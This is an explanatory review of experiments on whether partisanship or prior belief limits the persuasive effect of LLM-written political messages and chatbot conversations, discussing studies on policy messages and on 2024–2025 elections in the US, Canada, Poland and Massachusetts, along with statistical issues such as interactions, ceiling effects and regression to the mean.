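# Does Partisanship or Prior Belief Limit AI Persuasion? Evidence from Policy and Election Studies

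## What it would mean for partisanship or prior belief to limit persuasion

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write messages and hold conversations. Since late 2022, researchers have been testing whether LLMs can change people's political attitudes. In a typical experiment, participants say where they stand on a policy or a candidate, read a message or talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then answer the same question again. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) used written messages, and *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues) used conversations. In both, the average participant moved toward the side the AI argued for.

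The same average effect can come from different patterns of persuasion. Suppose a message raises support for a carbon tax by three points. It may have raised support by three points in every group, or by six points among Democrats and not at all among Republicans. In the second case, party loyalty would keep the message from persuading roughly half of the public, and sending it out would widen the gap between the parties.

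### Four claims that often run together

"Partisanship limits persuasion" can mean at least four things:

- Supporters of one party move less than supporters of the other.
- People move less toward a position they already oppose than toward one they favor.
- People with strong views move less than people with weak ones.
- People discount a messenger they take to be on the other side.

Either partisanship or prior belief could limit persuasion without the other. If every message in an experiment argues for gun control and Republicans move less, the reason could be something about Republicans, or it could be that most opponents of gun control are Republicans. To tell the difference, researchers need to test arguments on both sides. If Democrats resist the conservative argument about as much as Republicans resist the liberal one, then the resistance comes from opposing the position being argued,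 not from belonging to a particular party.

How strongly people feel about an issue is also distinct from how extreme their position is. Taber and Lodge (2006) measured both among students in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, and the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.20. Some students took extreme positions without caring much about the issue, and some moderates felt strongly about theirs.

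In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) distinguishes persuasive information (facts and arguments that point in a direction) from group cues, which tell people what positions different groups hold. When survey respondents learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republicans usually like it more and Democrats like it less. The same argument might therefore work differently when the messenger has a party label. A chatbot has no party label by default, but people may assume one. *Emotional Campaigning in Politics*, a study of political advertisements, found that a match between the viewer's party and the ad's party affected responses even when viewers had only guessed the ad's party.

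### Two expectations from research on human persuasion

Motivated reasoning is the theory that people discount evidence that conflicts with their political loyalties or existing beliefs. In Taber and Lodge's version, people want to be accurate but also want to defend what they already think, and their likes and dislikes come to mind before they deliberate. They therefore look for flaws in arguments they dislike and accept those they like with little scrutiny.

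Taber and Lodge tested this in two experiments with 126 and 136 students. In one task, students rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action, after being told to be as objective as possible. Students with strong views, and those who knew most about politics, rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. They also spent 25 to 50 percent longer on the arguments they disagreed with, and when asked to list their thoughts, students mostly criticized those arguments. In another task, students could choose which arguments to read, and the knowledgeable ones chose 70 to 75 percent of theirs from like-minded groups. By the end, the students with strong views and those who knew most had mostly become more extreme. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated the affirmative action arguments, final attitudes were about 27 percent more extreme than initial ones.

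On this theory, people should move less toward positions they oppose, and those with strong views should resist most. The extreme case would be backlash, where an unwelcome argument pushes people the other way. Taber and Lodge accept that strong and credible counterevidence can persuade committed people, but they expect this to be difficult.

Coppock instead expects persuasion to happen "in parallel", meaning that groups that start far apart move in the same direction by about the same amount, and so remain far apart. The strong form of this hypothesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock concedes is easy to refute with a large enough sample. The weak form is that backlash doesn't occur, and there was no backlash in any of the book's many experiments. The effects are small, roughly five percentage points for an op-ed or a video advertisement, and a third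 to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

Persuasion "in parallel" can still differ in size between parties, as one of these experiments shows. Coppock and two coauthors had people read a newspaper op-ed by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax, while a control group read nothing. On a seven-point scale, the op-ed raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans recruited online and by 0.54 among Democrats. Coppock reads this as persuasion in parallel because both groups moved toward the argument. But the Republicans moved about twice as far, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the 0.59-point gap, which has a standard error of 0.25 based on the reported standard errors. The data therefore count against backlash but are compatible with a partial limit on persuasion. They can't show whether partisanship or prior belief would be the limit, because the Democrats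 were reading an argument that many of them opposed, from a senator whom the op-ed identified as a Republican.

Coppock accepts that people dislike unwelcome arguments, criticize them and avoid them. The dispute is over whether disliking an argument stops it from persuading. Coppock's randomized experiments are better evidence about attitude change than Taber and Lodge's work, because neither of Taber and Lodge's tasks had a control group. The change between their two measurements might have come from something other than the arguments, including answering twice. In the task where students picked their own reading, they may also have moved toward whatever they mostly read. This second objection doesn't apply to the rating task, in which everybody saw the same eight arguments.

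Even a clear finding that opponents move less wouldn't establish motivated reasoning. Coppock gives the example of a climate skeptic who puts the probability of climate change at 1 percent and thinks scientists would almost certainly report warming whether or not it is real (with probability 0.99 if it is and 0.98 if it isn't). By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a new report of warming should raise the skeptic's estimate to only 1.01 percent, even if the skeptic has no wish to protect a belief. Druckman and McGrath (2018) similarly suggest that the partisan divide over climate change may reflect disagreement over which information is credible.

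### Why campaigns persuade so few people

Research on real campaigns gives a more pessimistic picture of persuasion in general. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new studies. Their best guess from the existing experiments was that contact in the two months before a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. Earlier contact sometimes had an immediate effect, but it had faded by election day.

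Kalla and Broockman attribute much of this to party labels. By the end of a general election campaign most voters know which candidate belongs to their party, and further arguments rarely outweigh that. One canvassing organization had no detectable average effect in their late-2016 experiments, but the year before it had raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in a Democratic primary, where voters couldn't use party labels to choose. Campaigns on ballot measures, which also lack a party label, moved votes by about three points on average.

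Apart from the party label, primaries also differ from general elections because voters know less about the candidates. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (2023), Broockman and Kalla tested this second explanation with 113,742 participants and 291 messages during the 2020 presidential election. Democracy Chronicles' *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info* reports that people were more persuadable about candidates they knew less about, that messages with more information persuaded more, and that some partisans defected. Small campaign effects therefore partly reflect that voters have already heard the arguments, and are weak evidence that party loyalty prevents new arguments from persuading them.

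Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, warn that experiments probably overstate campaign effects when they are run away from the noise of a real election and voters' partisan identities are not fully active. If so, survey experiments could also understate how much partisanship limits persuasion.

### How an experiment would show a limit

Researchers first randomly assign people to a persuasive message or a neutral one. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between the two groups. A limit on persuasion would appear as moderation, meaning that the treatment effect differs between kinds of people. Take an invented experiment with a message in favor of a carbon tax, in which the entries are average changes on a 100-point scale of support:

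| | Neutral message | Persuasive message | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +1 | +6 | 5 |
| Republicans | +1 | +4 | 3 |

With equal numbers in each party, the average treatment effect is 4. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, here 2 points. In practice researchers usually estimate it with a regression such as

after = a + b·T + c·R + d·(T × R) + e·before

where T is 1 for people who got the persuasive message and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. The coefficient b is the effect among Democrats (5), b + d is the effect among Republicans (3), and d is the interaction term (−2). The "before" answer soaks up differences between people that existed all along, which makes the other estimates more precise.

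Even a good estimate of d doesn't show that party loyalty caused the difference, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a party. Republicans and Democrats also differ in age, religion, what they have read and whom they trust, and Coppock points out that party may only be a marker for whichever of these is responsible.

Ceiling effects and regression to the mean can both distort the comparison. If a message would move everyone by five points given enough room, a person at 50 goes to 55, but a supporter at 97 can rise by only 3 and so looks less persuadable. Regression to the mean occurs because people's survey answers vary from day to day. Someone who usually answers around 8 may answer 3 one day and will probably answer near 8 when asked again, which looks like a five-point gain even if nothing persuaded them. Near the top of the scale, the same effect tends to lower the second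 answer.

For a message in favor of a policy, both distortions make opponents seem to move more than they did and supporters seem to move less. Random assignment corrects for regression to the mean, because opponents who read the neutral message drift upward by the same amount and the comparison subtracts that drift. A pre-to-post change with no control group is therefore poor evidence about who is persuadable. A control group does not correct for the ceiling, but a scale built from several questions helps somewhat, and Taber and Lodge used six items partly for this reason.

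The ceiling can make it unclear which group moved more. In polling figures that Coppock discusses, approval of President George W. Bush rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, from 88 to 98 percent among Republicans and from 30 to 81 percent among Democrats. In percentage points, approval rose about five times as much among Democrats. But as a share of those who had not already approved, the rise was larger among Republicans, at 83 percent compared with 73 percent among Democrats.

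### Why differences between groups are hard to establish

Detecting moderation takes far more data than detecting an average effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) derives that figure for an experiment with two equal groups. With N participants whose answers have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large, 4σ/√N, because the interaction compares four cells of N/4 people instead of two halves. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, as in the carbon tax example, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction equally well takes 4² = 16 times as many participants.

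With σ at 20 points, researchers would need about 780 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect of 4 points, and about 12,500 for the same chance of detecting the 2-point difference between the parties. With only 780, they would detect the difference about one time in ten, and the statistically significant estimates would average around 7 points, more than three times the true difference.

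The factor of 16 depends on how big the limit is. If the message moved Democrats by 8 points and Republicans by 0, the interaction would be twice the average effect, and the original 780 people would be enough. An experiment large enough to show that an AI message works can therefore usually rule out that it works on only one party, but it provides little evidence about whether one party moves somewhat less than the other.

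Exploratory analyses, which researchers did not publicly register in advance, also deserve less weight because there are many ways to divide survey respondents into groups. With twenty independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5 percent level is about 64 percent. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, this sort of searching is probably the main reason so many published studies seem to have found interactions. Kalla and Broockman used average effects in their meta-analysis when the original studies had emphasized subgroups chosen after the fact.

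The blog's other possible explanation is that researchers find a significant effect in one group but not in the other, and mistakenly infer from this that the groups differ. Coppock's flat tax experiment shows why this inference fails. In a second sample, of policy professionals, the effect was significant among Republicans (0.52, standard error 0.25) but not among Democrats (0.29, standard error 0.20). But the difference between the two effects is 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.32, so the data are quite consistent with no difference. Bai and colleagues did test directly whether the effects differed by party and by prior support, though these analyses were exploratory.

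## Written policy messages: the Stanford experiments

Bai and colleagues published their three experiments in July 2025 but ran them in November and December 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They measured American participants' support for a policy before and after they read a message, averaging answers to five questions into a score from 0 to 100.

Studies 1 and 2 had four conditions. One group read a message that an LLM had written to win support for the policy. A second group read a message by a lay writer, who worked from the same prompt and could win $100 for the most persuasive entry. A third read an LLM message that another person had chosen from five as the most likely to persuade. The control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing. Study 3 had only the LLM and control conditions, but it covered four policies, with each participant reading about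 one.

The effects below are differences from the control group in points of support, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the LLM messages:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Public smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Participants | 1,203 | 2,016 | 1,610 |
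| Democrats / Republicans | 551 / 219 | 780 / 760 | 809 / 333 |
| LLM message | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) |
| Lay writer's message | 3.36 | 2.35 | – |
| LLM message picked by a person | 5.04 | 2.35 | – |

The LLM messages were about as persuasive as the lay writers' messages. The difference was 0.26 points in favor of the LLM in Study 1 and 0.52 points in favor of the lay writers in Study 2, and neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence intervals are wide enough that either kind of message could be better by one or two points, which is a lot compared with effects of two to four points.

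Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023), a news report on the preprint, lists five policies on which support rose significantly. Automatic voter registration is not among them, but Study 3 assigned only about 400 people to each policy, so the omission is weak evidence that the messages failed on that issue.

Before assigning people to conditions in Studies 1 and 2, the researchers excluded anyone whose support was above 95. This reduces the ceiling effect, but the results by prior support therefore don't cover the policy's firmest supporters. Study 3 had no such exclusion.

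### Differences by party and by prior support

Bai and colleagues pooled Studies 1 and 2 for their exploratory tests of party and prior support. They measured party on a seven-point scale and recoded it to run from 0 for a strong Democrat to 1 for a strong Republican. The party coefficient is therefore the predicted difference in treatment effect between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

| Message | Strong Republican minus strong Democrat | Change in effect per point of prior support | Reader starting at 80 minus reader starting at 20 |
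|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | −5.16 (−8.16 to −2.16) | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | 3.0 |
| Lay writer | −3.93 (−6.95 to −0.90) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 0.0 |
| LLM, picked by a person | −2.42 (−5.48 to 0.65) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | 0.6 |

The model thus predicts that an LLM message moves a strong Republican 5.16 points less than a strong Democrat, or 0.86 points less for each step along the seven-point scale. That gap is about twice the average effect of the LLM messages, which was only about 2.5 points across the two studies, weighted by their size. If the average participant stood halfway between the parties, the predicted effect would be about 5 points for strong Democrats and about zero for strong Republicans.

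The estimate of zero effect for strong Republicans is a rough extrapolation, because the main article doesn't report separate effects for Democrats and Republicans. The confidence interval on the gap is wide enough that the true effect on strong Republicans could be about a point in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with a partial limit on persuasion, a complete limit, or slight backlash.

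Pooling the studies could have created some of this gap between Democrats and Republicans. The LLM messages had a smaller average effect in the gun study, and 78 percent of the Republicans were in that study, compared with 59 percent of the Democrats. But if both parties had responded identically within each study, this imbalance would have produced a gap of only about a third of a point, so it can't explain most of the result.

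The LLM messages also moved readers more when their prior support was higher. The effect grew by 0.05 points for each point of prior support, so a reader who starts at 80 should move 3 points more than one who starts at 20 (60 × 0.05). If a reader in the middle gains 2.5 points, the supporter gains about 4 and the opponent about 1. A ceiling effect would make supporters move less, so it can't explain why they moved more.

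In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, an article from Stanford's business school, Walsh (2025) presents this as a possible source of polarization. In the example above, both readers would move toward the policy, but the gap between them would grow from 60 points to 63. That increase is modest, and the pattern behind it appeared clearly in only one of the three persuasive conditions.

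### Is the pattern specific to AI?

The party gap probably isn't specific to AI messages. Democrats also moved more than Republicans when a lay person had written the message, and the two gaps differ by only 1.23 points. The standard error of that difference is roughly 1.5 points, given that the groups were about the same size and both gaps were estimated against the same control group. The difference is therefore not good evidence that party matters more for AI messages than for human ones.

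The estimated gap for the hand-picked LLM messages was 2.42 points in the same direction. It was not statistically significant, but it was also not clearly different from either of the other two gaps.

Prior support is harder to interpret. The coefficient was significant for LLM messages but not for human ones. A rough comparison using the published figures gives a difference of 0.05 between the two coefficients, with a standard error of about 0.016. A difference of roughly three standard errors would be unlikely to arise by chance alone if this were the only comparison of interest, but the article reports six interactions from these exploratory analyses alone.

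The third condition gives another reason to doubt the difference between AI and human messages. The hand-picked messages came from the same pool of 50 LLM messages per study, yet their effect barely depended on prior support. If LLM messages generally worked better on supporters, the hand-picked ones should have too, unless the people choosing them happened to favor messages that appealed to opponents. The difference is worth testing again, but the evidence for it isn't yet reliable.

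In the gun study, the researchers asked readers who they thought had written the text. Only about 6 percent of those who read an LLM message chose "an artificial intelligence program", so the results, at least in that study, cannot be a reaction to AI as a messenger either.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether telling readers that AI wrote a message changes how persuasive it is. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and attributed it to an expert AI, to a human policy expert, or to no one. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. The label's effect didn't differ significantly by party.

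That is evidence about the messenger, and it doesn't show that the messages worked equally well on members of both parties. The 9.74 points are also a before-and-after change measured without a control group, and the researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people have firm views. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the effects in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

### Messages that argue in only one direction

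All the persuasive messages in Bai and colleagues' experiments argued for policies, most of which Democrats tend to favor. On guns, Pew Research Center (2021) found that large shares of Democrats strongly favored restrictions on buying guns and owning certain weapons, while Republican support was weaker. Republicans in Study 2 were therefore usually reading an argument for the other side's position, while Democrats were usually reading one for their own.

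The party gap could therefore reflect something about Republicans, or resistance in both parties to the other side's policies. A message *against* the weapons ban would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but nobody in the experiment read one.

Measuring prior support doesn't solve this. It does suggest that the party gap isn't only a matter of where people started. Even if strong Democrats and strong Republicans began 60 points apart, the estimated slope for LLM messages would account for only 3 of the 5.16 points. For the lay writers' messages, prior support made no difference at all, but there was still a party gap of almost 4 points. (These comparisons are loose, because the estimates are uncertain and a ceiling effect could hide part of the influence of prior support.)

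But a Democrat and a Republican who both start at 50 on the weapons ban can still differ in how much the argument seems to come from their own side. The Republican may know that the ban is a Democratic cause, or find that the message appeals to values more common among Democrats. The human messages may have been especially likely to make such appeals, since the researchers accepted only writers whose own support was at least 60.

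The main article gives only a pooled estimate for the two policies. Separate results would help a little in explaining the gap. The smoking ban was much less polarized than the weapons ban, so if the gap comes from resisting the other party's policies, it should be smaller for smoking. The article also reports no party or prior-support interaction for Study 3, whose larger number of policies would have made it easier to tell whether the gap depends on the issue.

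### GPT-4 in the voice of a party

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier studies, including Bai and colleagues' work, for pushing everyone toward a single viewpoint. In their own experiment, from late 2023, they tested messages on both sides of three issues: vaccine mandates, deportations, and whether US elections are rigged. Of the 4,955 participants, 2,454 were Democrats and 2,501 were Republicans.

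GPT-4 wrote some of the messages normally and others in the language of a partisan Democrat or Republican, under instructions not to reveal the party outright. Political consultants wrote the rest. Participants in the control group read no messages, and everyone else read three that were either all for or all against the listed positions.

Matching GPT-4's assumed party to the reader's made little difference on average. Matched messages were more persuasive than mismatched ones by 1.71 points when arguing for a position and 0.58 points when arguing against it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Two of the six combinations of issue and direction were exceptions. Matching added 4.26 points to the effect of the argument that elections are rigged and 3.69 points to that of the argument against vaccine mandates.

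This is a weak test of whether people discount a messenger from the other party. Participants correctly identified the role-playing model's party just 46 percent of the time, so many didn't notice whether it matched their own. A message openly labeled with a party might have produced a larger difference.

The supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports results by party only for Democrats, on positions Democrats would normally reject, although the design would allow broader results. When GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat, it moved Democratic readers 12.99 points further than the consultants did toward the view that elections are rigged. Its advantage was 8.43 points for messages favoring deportations and 7.44 points for messages opposing vaccine mandates.

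These figures suggest that arguments from the other side can persuade Democrats. But they compare GPT-4's messages with the consultants' messages, not with the control group, so they don't measure how much GPT-4 changed Democrats' minds. All eight consultants were Democrats, and they may have been bad at arguing for positions they opposed. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the consultants wrote shorter messages for those positions, but length is a crude measure of effort and a poor measure of skill.

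The figures also don't show whether Democrats moved less than Republicans. The experiment has all the groups needed for that comparison, but its pre-registered analyses tested whether role-play helped and whether GPT-4 beat the consultants. Participants gave their opinions only after reading, so the experiment can't show how the effect depended on an individual's prior attitude.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, measured people's positions first. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against each participant's position on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom, so some people read liberal arguments and others conservative ones. The different forms of persuasion, including a single generic message, moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points on average. People can evidently be moved toward a position they oppose. But because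 every participant read arguments against their own position, the study can't show whether people who already agreed with the arguments would have moved more.

All of these experiments used models that are now old. Bai and colleagues compared their GPT-3 messages with messages GPT-4 wrote in November 2023, found the language very similar, and expected their results to hold for newer models. That is a reasonable guess about the average effect, but similar wording is little evidence about whether the party gap would remain.

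*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested messages from 24 models, including the newer GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, on 25,982 Americans in April and May 2024. Messages from a model of average size had an effect of 5.77 points. The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), lists ten positions, some liberal and some conservative, such as abolishing the electoral college and adding restrictions at the border. This is a better mix than six policies all argued from one side, though each issue still had messages in only one direction. The sample also leaned Democratic, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates would be too high if Democrats are especially receptive to persuasive messages.

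## Conversations about candidates and a ballot measure

The policy-message experiments don't show whether both sides resist arguments against their own position. Election experiments come closer to showing this, because researchers can randomly assign voters to an AI that argues for one candidate or the other. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reports three such experiments and a fourth on a Massachusetts ballot measure.

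### One conversation from start to finish

The American experiment ran from August 22 to September 5, 2024. Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), rated their chances of voting, and said how they would vote if the election were held that day. They then named either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, depending on the version they were assigned, and wrote a few sentences on why it mattered and what they thought of the candidates' views.

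The AI was randomly assigned a candidate to support. It was given the person's answers and instructed to be respectful and fact-based. If it supported Harris, its goals were to move this person toward her and to make them less likely to vote at all, for example by arguing that a single vote makes no difference. An AI supporting Trump would have encouraged the same person to vote. The person and the AI exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes, and then the person answered the opening questions again.

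Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told them it was neutral and non-judgmental, according to the methods text in the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies. But Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. If the methods text is right, people had little reason at the outset to see the AI as a political opponent, so the experiments don't test how people treat a messenger from the other side.

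### The gap between two opposed AIs

None of the three candidate experiments had a neutral conversation for comparison. The main result is therefore the gap in candidate preference between people who talked with one AI and people who talked with its rival, adjusted for where they started. The figures for Canada and Poland come from the standard version of the conversation, and the intervals are 95 percent confidence intervals:

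| Election | Candidates | Participants | Gap on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.88 (2.02 to 3.74) |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.05 (7.52 to 12.57) |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.94 (6.68 to 13.20) |

If the two AIs in each country were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland.

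In the United States, the gap was slightly larger among people who leaned toward Trump. It grew by 0.77 points for each standard deviation of prior preference (roughly 42 points on the scale). The model predicts a gap of about 2 points for someone who started at the Harris end and about 4 for someone who started at the Trump end. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.038) and remained so after a correction for multiple testing that a referee had requested (adjusted p = 0.022). Passing the correction adds little evidence, though, because this method can lower a p-value, as it did here.

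The corresponding estimates were 1.11 in Canada (−1.51 to 3.72) and 2.13 in Poland (−1.32 to 5.59), neither significant. Among the Poles who talked with a GPT model, the gap clearly grew with support for Nawrocki, by 6.20 points per standard deviation. It didn't among those who talked with the Chinese model DeepSeek, and with only 523 people across the two models, the GPT result could easily be due to chance.

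In all three countries, supporters of the right-leaning candidate moved at least as much as everyone else, as far as we can tell from the estimates. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, strong Republicans moved less than strong Democrats, but the AI was arguing for policies that Democrats mostly favor. The American election result makes it less likely that Republicans are harder for an AI to persuade in general.

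An interaction of zero does not show that people are open to arguments against their own candidate. If everyone moved 3 points toward an AI on their own side and ignored an AI on the other side, the gap between the two effects would be 3 points among both Trump and Harris supporters, and the interaction would be zero. The interaction could also be zero if people at both ends of the scale moved less than people in the middle, because it only measures whether the gap rises or falls steadily from one end to the other.

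### Did opposing participants move more?

Lin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversation. In all three countries, answers changed more among people whose AI favored the other candidate than among people whose AI favored their own. Polskie Radio, citing Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, reports that likely Trump voters in the United States moved 3.9 points toward Harris after talking with the pro-Harris AI, and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points toward Trump after talking with the pro-Trump one.

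These are pre-to-post changes, so regression to the mean could have inflated them. Here is an invented example in which both AIs are equally persuasive and the answers of Trump supporters also drift 2 points toward the middle for no political reason:

| Trump supporters who talked with | Persuasion | Drift | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the pro-Harris AI | 2 toward Harris | 2 toward Harris | 4 toward Harris |
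| the pro-Trump AI | 2 toward Trump | 2 toward Harris | 0 |

The measured changes would be the same if there were no drift, the pro-Harris AI had moved people by 4 points, and the pro-Trump AI had moved nobody. Researchers would need a neutral group to tell these cases apart. The gap between the two AIs is 4 points in both cases because the drift cancels out.

Drift over eight minutes is probably modest, but there are signs of it. Carney supporters who had put their chances of voting at 100 percent gave answers 1.2 points lower after an AI had urged them to vote. Lin and colleagues attribute a similar decline in Poland to regression to the mean. But when an AI supporting Nawrocki avoided using facts and Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points toward Trzaskowski, they say the AI caused the shift. It may have, but drift is at least as plausible, and drift of that size could account for most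 of the changes among opposing participants in the United States.

Ceiling effects also distort the comparison. The American sample was so polarized that most supporters of the AI's candidate started at or very near the end of the scale, as the authors acknowledge in the *Peer Review File*. Two referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, suggested excluding people who had no room to move. The authors replied that they already reported supporters and opponents separately. Separate reporting keeps the ceiling from hiding movement among opponents, but it doesn't make supporters a fair comparison group.

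However, the ceiling suggests that opponents probably were persuaded. An AI can't raise someone's rating above 100 and can at most keep it from drifting down. People who started near the end of the scale therefore can't have added much to the gap by moving toward their own candidate, so most of their contribution must come from those who heard the case for the other candidate. It is unknown whether opponents were more persuadable than supporters would have been with room to move.

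### Strong views on psychedelics

The Massachusetts experiment did have a control group, but only for participants with strong views. It took place in the week before the November 2024 election, with 501 participants, and concerned Question 4, a proposal to legalize and regulate some psychedelic substances. Strong opponents talked with either an AI that argued for a "yes" vote or a control AI that argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong supporters talked with either an AI that argued for a "no" vote or the control AI. Everyone else talked with a "yes" AI or a "no" AI.

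| Prior view | Participants | Comparison | Difference in support, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | "Yes" AI minus control | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| In between | 193 | "Yes" AI minus "no" AI | +22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strong supporters | 209 | "No" AI minus control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

Both groups with strong views moved toward the position they opposed, and the control groups rule out regression to the mean as the explanation.

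The table's 22.7 points for people in the middle is the sum of two effects, the "yes" AI raising support and the "no" AI lowering it, so it doesn't show that this group moved most. If the two effects were equally strong, each AI moved the middle group by about 11 points. Strong opponents would then have moved somewhat further than the middle group, and strong supporters about half as far. But the "yes" AI may have moved the middle group by 17 points and the "no" AI by 6, in which case strong views made almost no difference in either direction. The actual split can't be determined because there was no control group for people in the middle.

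A separate question about whether psychedelics should be legal partly avoids this problem. The "yes" AI moved strong opponents by 17.2 points. In the middle group, the gap between the two AIs was 16.1 points, so neither can have moved that group by more than 16.1 points unless one of them backfired. The estimate for strong opponents is imprecise (8.8 to 25.6), but it doesn't suggest that they resisted more than people with weaker views.

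Strong opponents also seem to have moved further than strong supporters on Question 4, by about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 5. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the authors removed a sentence that speculated about it.

This is the best evidence in the four experiments on whether strong views limit persuasion, and it suggests that they don't limit it much. But psychedelics are an issue without a clear party label, and people may hold firm views on them without having heard many arguments, whereas most people have heard many arguments about Donald Trump.

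### Votes, turnout and the following month

A move from 100 to 96 on a preference scale may not change anyone's vote, so the researchers also asked about vote choice. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump AI. Neither increase differed significantly between Harris and Trump supporters, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that one side could have changed by almost 2 points more than the other. In Canada and Poland, roughly 10 percent of people who had not planned to vote for the AI's candidate switched to that candidate in the standard conversations, according to the *Peer Review File*.

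Lin and colleagues suggest that the AIs gained American votes both by changing opponents' preferences and by making supporters more likely to vote. Harris supporters' stated chances of voting rose by 2.4 points after they talked with the pro-Harris AI, and Trump supporters' rose by 2.6 points after they talked with the pro-Trump one. The AIs' attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect. In Canada, neither AI significantly raised turnout intentions among its candidate's supporters, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski AI did.

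The researchers contacted the American participants again after an average of 41 days, and 84 percent responded. They estimate that about a third of each person's initial change in candidate preference remained, or a quarter if everyone who didn't respond had gone back to their original view. They based this estimate on the correlation between people's early and later changes. When they compared the two randomly assigned groups directly, 26 percent of the original gap remained, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the effect probably lasted, but the follow-up was too small for the direct comparison to establish this.

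### Facts, accuracy and motivated reasoning

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the AIs not to use facts or evidence. With this instruction, the gap between the opposed AIs fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland. Only in Poland, they also tested telling the AI not to personalize its arguments and giving it no advice on how to persuade. Neither change made a significant difference.

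One referee found the no-facts instructions confusing and doubted that an AI could produce anything meaningful under them. The authors responded with sample messages, one of which compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters. Their analysis of the conversations shows that the instructions nearly eliminated facts but also sharply reduced counterarguments and questions meant to make people think. The experiments therefore show that substantive argument matters, but they can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of reasoning in general.

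The facts did not have to be correct to persuade people. Lin and colleagues had a model from the AI search company Perplexity rate the accuracy of the AIs' statements from 0 to 100. Statements for Trump scored 22.5 points lower than statements for Harris. In standard conversations, statements for the right-leaning side also scored lower in the other two countries, by about 2 points in Canada and 6 in Poland. The ratings are imperfect, since the model sometimes marked a passage down for being one-sided. But its ratings of a separate set of news articles matched those of professional fact-checkers well, and a panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans agreed on average with all 80 American ratings they reviewed.

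The less accurate AIs were no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The researchers didn't vary accuracy at random, so its causal effect remains untested. The difference in accuracy also complicates the comparison between parties. Harris voters may have moved less than Trump voters because they were more resistant, or because the AI they talked with had a weaker case.

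In the *Peer Review File*, the authors argue that these findings are "starkly inconsistent" with motivated reasoning. They take the theory to mean that political loyalties blind people to unwelcome facts. Yet facts made the AIs more persuasive, and the people for whom the facts were unwelcome changed most.

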